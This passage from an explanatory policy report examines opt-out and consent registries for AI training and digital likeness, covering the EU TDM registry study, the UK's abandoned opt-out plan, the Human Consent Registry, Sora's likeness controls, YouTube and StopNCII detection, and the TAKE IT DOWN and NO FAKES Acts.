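The project's backers want to go further. In *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, Keller and Posth (2026) propose a network of certified registries in which public institutions play a role. They argue that Europe still has no reliable way to get an opt-out to the companies that must respect it. Posth represents Liccium, one of the organisations behind CommonsDB, so he has a stake in the proposal, but the studies of robots.txt support their complaint.

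The Commission hasn't committed to a registry. It says it will consider the next steps, according to *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, a notice from OPI, the Greek copyright office. A wider consultation on copyright and AI closed on 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

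### Cost, burden, ownership and compliance

The study includes indicative cost scenarios. STM, the trade association for academic publishers, says in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that a registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would not settle whether AI companies would comply.

Looking up codes is unlikely to be the main expense. If each lookup took a hundredth of a second, a billion would take about 116 days in sequence, but less than three hours with 1,000 running at once. A registry also needs staff for as long as it exists to check who registered what, correct mistakes and handle disputes. American registries of medical wishes struggled with this kind of work.

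Registration could also take individuals a long time. A photographer with 20,000 pictures who spent one minute on each would need more than 330 hours. Supporters reply that software can compute the codes and submit the records automatically, and that the study calls for both bulk uploads and simple forms. This answers most of the objection for people who keep their work in one folder and know the registry exists, but it does little for those who have never heard of it. More than half of the artists surveyed by Liu and colleagues had never heard of robots.txt, which is decades old.

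Checking ownership is harder to automate. A fingerprint identifies a picture but can't show who took it, and the proposed registry wouldn't decide who owns a work. A song may have several writers, a performer and a record company, and they may disagree about AI training. Someone could also register other people's works, by mistake or out of malice. *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on a technology-industry site, raises a similar objection to opt-outs stored in a file's metadata, because people can alter metadata and it can't reliably show ownership.

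Fingerprints solve the problem of lost metadata but don't prevent false claims, for which the study proposes a dispute procedure. A false opt-out does limited damage because it keeps a work out of training without giving the claimant any money or control over the work's sale. The harm would be greater if the registry later supported licensing, as Wolters Kluwer's post suggests it could, because a false claimant might then collect someone else's fees.

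The industry post argues that the Commission should leave the choice of opt-out formats to international standards bodies, which are already working on improvements to robots.txt. That would be less work for developers, who already read the file, but the photographer would still have no say over copies on other people's sites. *Technical TDM Opt Out Solutions*, from the German industry association Bitkom, found that none of seven existing formats had reached significant adoption. Any new system, including a registry, could have the same problem.

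A registry can't force developers to consult it. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission's consultation, proposes an EU registry of opt-outs but says that nobody respects existing tools such as robots.txt. European developers have a legal duty to identify opt-outs, though, and a registry would make it much harder for them to argue that they couldn't find one. A regulator with access to a developer's dataset could check the dataset against the registry and count the registered works in it. Outsiders without that access would be no better able to detect a breach than they are now.

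### When a refusal takes effect

A registry raises the question of how late an opt-out can come. This question mostly doesn't arise with robots.txt, which applies when a crawler visits. Developers can check a registry again before each training run and exclude works already in their datasets.

In *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION*, Spawning argues for checking opt-outs again later, because developers sometimes download the pictures in a dataset months or years after someone compiled it. OpenAI told the British government that repeated checks would create "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". The objection to retraining is strong because removing a work from a finished model is so expensive, but the objection to checking before a new run is weaker, since an automatic lookup could do most of the checking. A sensible rule would make an opt-out binding on every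 training run that starts after registration, without requiring developers to rebuild older models.

### Why the UK dropped its opt-out plan

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI developers train on any work they could lawfully access, unless the rightsholder had opted out. This was its preferred option of four and closely resembled the EU's rule. The government was considering a "do not train" registry, among other tools.

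The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, abandoned that preference. Of 11,520 responses to the government's consultation, 3% supported the opt-out plan, while 81% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. These figures don't measure public opinion, because most responses came from rightsholders and the creative industries, and many copied a template. But opposition also came from AI companies, which makes the result more convincing.

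Creators opposed the plan because they expected too few people to opt out, since individuals lack the time and knowledge to do it for every copy of every work. Several AI developers opposed it because they expected so many works to be opted out that the new right to train would be worth little.

European evidence suggests that both were partly right. Few of the websites in Lawenda's five countries had opted out, while most reputable news sites had refused at least one AI crawler. Under an opt-out rule, developers would probably get most of the web without asking but would still have to negotiate for much of its best journalism.

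The government gave strong opposition, gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in technology and foreign law as its reasons for the decision. It couldn't forecast how many works would remain available, so it couldn't tell whether the plan would help either side. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026).

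British law therefore still works as an opt-in system for commercial AI training, because developers generally need permission to copy works in the UK for that purpose. But large developers told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, an English court ruled that a model trained abroad could count as an infringing copy only if it contained copies of the works, and found no evidence that Stability's model, Stable Diffusion, did. The judgment was under appeal when the government published its report. For now, the British default protects creators mainly against developers who train in Britain, and few of the largest models are trained there.

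## Registries for a person's face and voice

A digital fingerprint can identify copies of a photograph, but it doesn't help the person in it if someone asks an AI system for new pictures of them. People need a way to record what others may do with their face and voice, and AI companies need a way to recognise them. The best-known registry so far mainly records people's preferences.

### The Human Consent Registry

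The actor Cate Blanchett opened the Human Consent Registry at the European Parliament on June 23, 2026. The non-profit behind it, which she co-founded, was then called RSL Media and is now the Human Consent Foundation. Registration is free and was open at the launch to people in the United States and the European Union. The process has four steps, according to RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026):

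1. The person creates a Human Consent ID and verifies their identity.
2. They choose a setting for their name, image, voice, movement and other personal attributes. The options are allowed, allowed with terms, and prohibited.
3. The registry turns the choice into a signal that software can read.
4. AI systems look up the signal before they use the person's identity.

The middle option covers conditions such as credit or payment. Actors and musicians with an agent can have requests sent to the agent.

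The fourth step depends entirely on AI companies. At the launch, RSL Media said only that AI systems "will be able to check" the registry. The foundation's website, *Protect Human Creativity*, lists supporters including Meryl Streep, Tom Hanks and the talent agency CAA, but it doesn't name any AI developer that checks the registry or give the number of registrations. Nobody outside the foundation can therefore estimate the registration rate, and the retrieval rate may well be zero.

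Clubic's *Cate Blanchett lance à Bruxelles un registre* (2026) points out that no company has to consult the registry. Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches 'Human Consent Registry' to Help Protect Your Likeness* also finds no method of enforcement, and warns that people who sign up give a lot of personal data to a third party. The form asks for details such as name, profession and a website or social media account.

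The law firm Venable is more hopeful in *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026). It accepts that the registry gives nobody a new right to sue, but expects responsible AI companies to check it to protect their reputations. In a case under existing law, such as the state laws that protect people's commercial use of their own image, an entry could also serve as evidence of what a person had agreed to. The argument about evidence is better, because concern for their reputations didn't make most websites honour Do Not Track, even though it had tens of millions of users.

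### Looking up a name or recognising a face

Even a willing developer would have trouble using the registry. If someone types "Cate Blanchett" into a video generator, the developer can look up the name. A request for "the actor who played Galadriel" takes more work, though a language model could probably identify her. But many people share a name, and if one John Smith has registered a refusal, the developer can't tell from the registry entry alone whether a user means him.

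The hardest case, and the most common one for people who aren't famous, is when someone uploads a photo of a classmate without a name and asks for a video. The biographical details that Gizmodo lists can't connect that photo to a registry entry, so the developer would need to compare the face with the faces of registered people. The same problem arises if a developer wants to keep a registered person out of its training data, because most pictures of people have no reliable caption.

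People may also record a choice under pressure. Venable warns that studios and other companies that control distribution could demand broad AI permissions as a condition of work. An actor might then choose "allowed with terms" because a contract requires it, and an AI developer couldn't tell that from the entry.

### Sora and Bryan Cranston

OpenAI had already tried its own consent system with Sora 2, a model that makes short videos with sound. It released the model on September 30, 2025, along with an app for sharing the videos. The system excluded living people by default. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves to prove their identity, then chose who could use their likeness, and could withdraw permission later. Film and television characters were allowed by default, so studios had to ask OpenAI to leave theirs out.

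Users soon shared videos of famous characters. On October 3, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that rightsholders would get more control, similar to the opt-in rule for likeness.

The rule for living people also failed in some cases. Sora produced the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, though he had never opted in, and he took the matter to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On October 20, OpenAI, Cranston, the union and several talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards against imitating people who hadn't opted in. OpenAI's policy had required people to opt in from the start, so the default did not change.

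A default refusal works only if the system can identify the person whose face it is generating. Sora had presumably learned Cranston's appearance from its training videos, and a filter on his name might not catch a request for the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*. People who weren't famous were at less risk, since the model hadn't learned their faces and Sora at first rejected uploaded photos of real people.

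Dead people had weaker protection, because the launch rules allowed videos of historical figures. After users made offensive videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI stopped the videos at his estate's request and let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask for the same. Families therefore had to know about Sora and opt out.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the app shut down the following month. The permissions people had recorded there were of no use to any other company's video generator. A shared registry would at least avoid that problem, if developers used it.

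### Noticing a fake

People are more likely to notice a fake video of themselves than to notice that a developer has trained on their photographs. Most fakes need an audience, and friends, fans or colleagues who see one may tell the person. In this respect, a fake is more like an unwanted sales call than like AI training, which leaves the person nothing to see.

But the audience may not include anyone who knows the person. Fraudsters can show an advertisement with a doctor's face only to older people in another country, and pupils can share a fake nude of a classmate in a private chat. A public video can also go unnoticed among the millions uploaded every day. Platforms have therefore begun to search for fakes themselves. They look for either a person's face or a particular picture, which determines what the person has to hand over.

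### Searching for a face on YouTube

YouTube's likeness detection tool searches for faces. In October 2025 YouTube began offering it to members of its Partner Program, who earn money from their videos, and in March 2026 it started a trial with politicians, government officials and journalists. It works like this:

1. The creator submits a government identity document and a short video of their face.
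2. YouTube's software compares the face with faces in newly uploaded videos.
3. The creator sees a list of possible matches and can ask YouTube to remove any of them.
4. YouTube decides whether to remove the video, taking into account whether it is parody or satire.

Unlike the Human Consent Registry, this tool has the platform do the looking up, so it doesn't matter whether the person who made the fake checked a registry or cares what it contains. But the tool acts only after publication and only on YouTube, so someone who finds the same video on another platform has to start again.

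Software recognises a face by measuring it and comparing the result with stored measurements, so YouTube can't search for people without a sample of their faces. Creators who fear imitation must send a clear recording and an identity document to Google, which owns YouTube and also makes video generators. In December 2025 critics pointed out that Google's general privacy policy seemed to allow training AI on such data. YouTube replied that it had never done so and used the recordings only to verify creators and run the tool. Creators can't check this themselves, and if the measurements leaked, they couldn't change their faces as they would a password.

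False matches are probably a smaller problem. If a platform checked a million new videos a day, each showing one face, against a million enrolled people, it would make a trillion comparisons. An error rate of one in a billion would then produce 1,000 false alerts a day, or about one per enrolled person every three years. Genuine videos will create far more work, because a face matcher finds real clips of a creator as well as fakes, and the creator has to sort them. Early in 2026 a YouTube executive said that creators had asked for few removals because most of the matches were harmless.

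### Searching for a picture without a face

StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL since 2021, helps adults stop the spread of intimate images that someone has shared, or threatens to share, without their consent. The person selects the picture on their own phone or computer, which computes a digital fingerprint of it. StopNCII receives only the fingerprint, so it doesn't collect faces. Participating platforms check the pictures people post against the fingerprint.

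For photographs, the fingerprint has 256 positions, four times as many as the picture code in the proposed EU registry of works. The fingerprints of unrelated pictures differ in about 128 positions, and platforms usually count two pictures as a match if theirs differ in 31 or fewer. This threshold catches slightly altered copies with very few false matches. Videos get an ordinary hash, so the list misses altered copies.

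By 2025 the list held more than a million fingerprints. Participating services included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Snapchat, Bumble, OnlyFans, Pornhub and the search engine Bing, and Google had announced that its search engine would join. Microsoft reported that Bing had acted on 268,899 images by the end of August 2024, which is good evidence that platforms use the list. That count doesn't measure how many people the list helped, since one picture can appear at hundreds of addresses, and it excludes pictures on sites that don't participate.

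StopNCII's more private design means it can find only pictures that the person already has. If a former partner makes ten new fakes from holiday photos, each one will go unmatched until the person obtains it and adds it to the list. A face search could find all ten, but only for people willing to submit their faces.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

American platforms now have a legal duty to remove intimate images published without consent, even if they have never joined StopNCII. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, made it a federal crime to publish such images, including realistic AI fakes, and gave platforms a year to set up a removal procedure. The duty to remove images had therefore not begun when people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women around the start of 2026.

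Since May 19, 2026, a platform that receives a valid request must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC can treat a failure to comply as a breach of its rules, with the same maximum penalty as for an illegal sales call. The penalty is a more credible threat against platforms that host pictures for the public than against robocallers, because these platforms usually have a known owner and assets.

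Free-speech groups object that the act gives the person who posted an image no procedure to challenge its removal and sets no specific penalty for false requests. With 48 hours to decide, a platform may find it safest to remove whatever someone reports. The objection is weaker for intimate images than for other content, since few people have a good reason to publish a stranger's nude picture. But a false report could still lead a platform to remove lawful pornography or news coverage.

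### What the NO FAKES Act would add

A bill before Congress would extend removal to imitations of any kind. The NO FAKES Act covers digital replicas, which it defines as highly realistic computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. Everyone would have a property right to authorise replicas of themselves. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate, *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), sets out a removal procedure for sites that mainly host users' uploads:

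1. The person, or someone acting for them, sends a signed notice that identifies the replica and where it is.
2. The site removes it as soon as that is technically and practically feasible.
3. The site also removes later uploads that match the replica's fingerprint.
4. The uploader can send a counter-notice, signed in front of a notary.
5. The site may then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the person sues.

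Under the bill, a fingerprint must be "effectively certain" not to match different material. That should prevent wrongful removals, but it may also let an altered copy through, and the person would then have to send another notice. Sites would have no duty to look for replicas beyond searching for matching uploads.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | NO FAKES Act (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Intimate images published without consent | Realistic replicas of a voice or appearance |
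| Time limit | 48 hours | As soon as feasible |
| Challenge by the uploader | No set procedure | Notarised counter-notice |
| Who takes platforms to court | The FTC | The person, or others with rights in the likeness |

Individuals who publish an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 per work, and companies at least $25,000. A platform that had made no good-faith effort to comply would owe $5,000 for each copy or display, up to $750,000 per work. Courts could award more if the actual loss was greater. The person could also obtain a subpoena ordering a platform to identify an anonymous uploader, but this only helps if the platform knows who the uploader is. The same problem arises with spoofed phone calls.

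### Would the bill give the registry force?

Venable suggests that the NO FAKES Act could give the Human Consent Registry legal force, because a company's failure to check an entry might be evidence that it knowingly disregarded someone's rights. The bill's text gives this reading only limited support.

Under the bill, most publishers would be liable only if they knew that a replica was unauthorised or wilfully avoided finding out. An entry marked "prohibited" would be strong evidence against a company that had read it. But the bill doesn't mention the registry, so companies would have no duty to check it, and some might decide it was safer not to.

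The bill would also protect the makers of general-purpose tools. A developer would be liable for supplying the software used to make a replica only if that software was mainly designed or marketed to imitate particular people without permission, or had little other commercial use. The maker of an ordinary video generator would therefore have little legal reason to consult a registry. A company that also hosted users' videos, as OpenAI did with Sora, could still have to remove replicas after a notice.

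Under the bill, silence counts as refusal, so nobody would need to register a refusal. A registry could be more useful for recording consent, but a general setting of "allowed" would probably not meet the bill's conditions for a licence to use a living person's likeness. The licence must be in writing and signed, must describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and can last no more than ten years. A court would have to approve any licence for a child's likeness.

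The bill would create a small registry. A person's heirs would hold the right for ten years after the death without registering. To keep it longer, they would have to show that they were still using the likeness in public and file a notice with the Copyright Office every five years, up to a limit of 70 years. The office would publish these entries online, so a film company could check whether anyone still controlled a dead actor's likeness. The law would give that question a definite answer, whereas it does not settle what a blank in the Human Consent Registry means.

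### The free-speech objections

The Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act unanimously by voice vote on June 18, 2026, though several senators had reservations (Donaldson, 2026). A coalition including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology had urged the committee not to advance the bill in that form (CMS, *The War on Digital Replicas*, 2026). Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt also raised free-speech concerns. Alex Padilla, a Democrat, commented on the obligations the bill would place on platforms (Cogent Strategies, *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, 2026).

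Cruz's example was Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles with AI-generated videos that showed him as Batman and Luke Skywalker. Cruz thought the law should protect such videos. The example is weak where the videos showed Pratt himself, because a candidate can authorise replicas of his own face. A video that imitated an opponent would be a better example. The bill exempts satire, parody, commentary, news and documentaries, unless the replica is sexually explicit.

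The more serious problem is that the exemptions may matter only after a platform has taken the video down. Removing a reported video costs the platform almost nothing, while keeping it up risks at least $25,000 if a court later decides it should have come down. The bill reduces that risk if the platform reasonably believed the video wasn't a replica, but not if it reasonably believed the video was satire.

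The uploader of a satirical video would then need a notary, and the person who complained would receive a copy of the counter-notice with the uploader's contact details. Anonymous critics of a powerful person might give up rather than identify themselves. Two weeks is also a long time for a video to be offline shortly before an election.

Supporters can point to the penalty of at least $25,000 for knowingly sending a false notice, which would also apply to senders who fail to consider the exemptions in good faith. The 2026 bill also added protection for libraries and universities, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The penalties might deter studios and politicians with money to lose, but an uploader harmed by a false notice would have to sue to collect. The procedure seems fair for an advertisement that steals an actor's voice, but much less fair for political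 satire.

The record industry supports the bill. Its trade body, the RIAA, promoted it in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), and record companies would be able to sue over replicas of artists under exclusive contract. María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean introduced a House version, according to Salazar's office (2026). The latest action listed in Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on June 24. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, as they did after earlier versions failed. If it passed, it would not take effect for another 180 days.

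### Denmark and Britain

Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025 as a change to copyright law. Under its draft, people could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice that others had shared without consent. The protection would continue for 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire. The government planned for it to start on March 31, 2026. As in the American bill, silence would count as refusal, so people wouldn't need to join a registry to have the right.

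British law gives people no general right to control their image. CMS describes narrower rules with gaps between them. Copyright protects a recording but not the identity of the person in it. Performers' rights are tied to a recorded performance, so they may not cover a new one by a cloned voice. People can sue for passing off when a business falsely implies their endorsement, but this helps famous people much more than unknown ones. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the government said it would explore options, including a new right over digital replicas.

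AI companies were still free to ignore Blanchett's registry five months after it opened, and performers pressed for a firmer commitment. In late November 2026, Blanchett, Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen signed an open letter asking for "personality rights", according to TechRadar's *Actors assemble to demand 'urgent' AI deepfake action*. About 5,000 performers signed it, and Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property expert, followed it with a petition to the British government, according to Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026).
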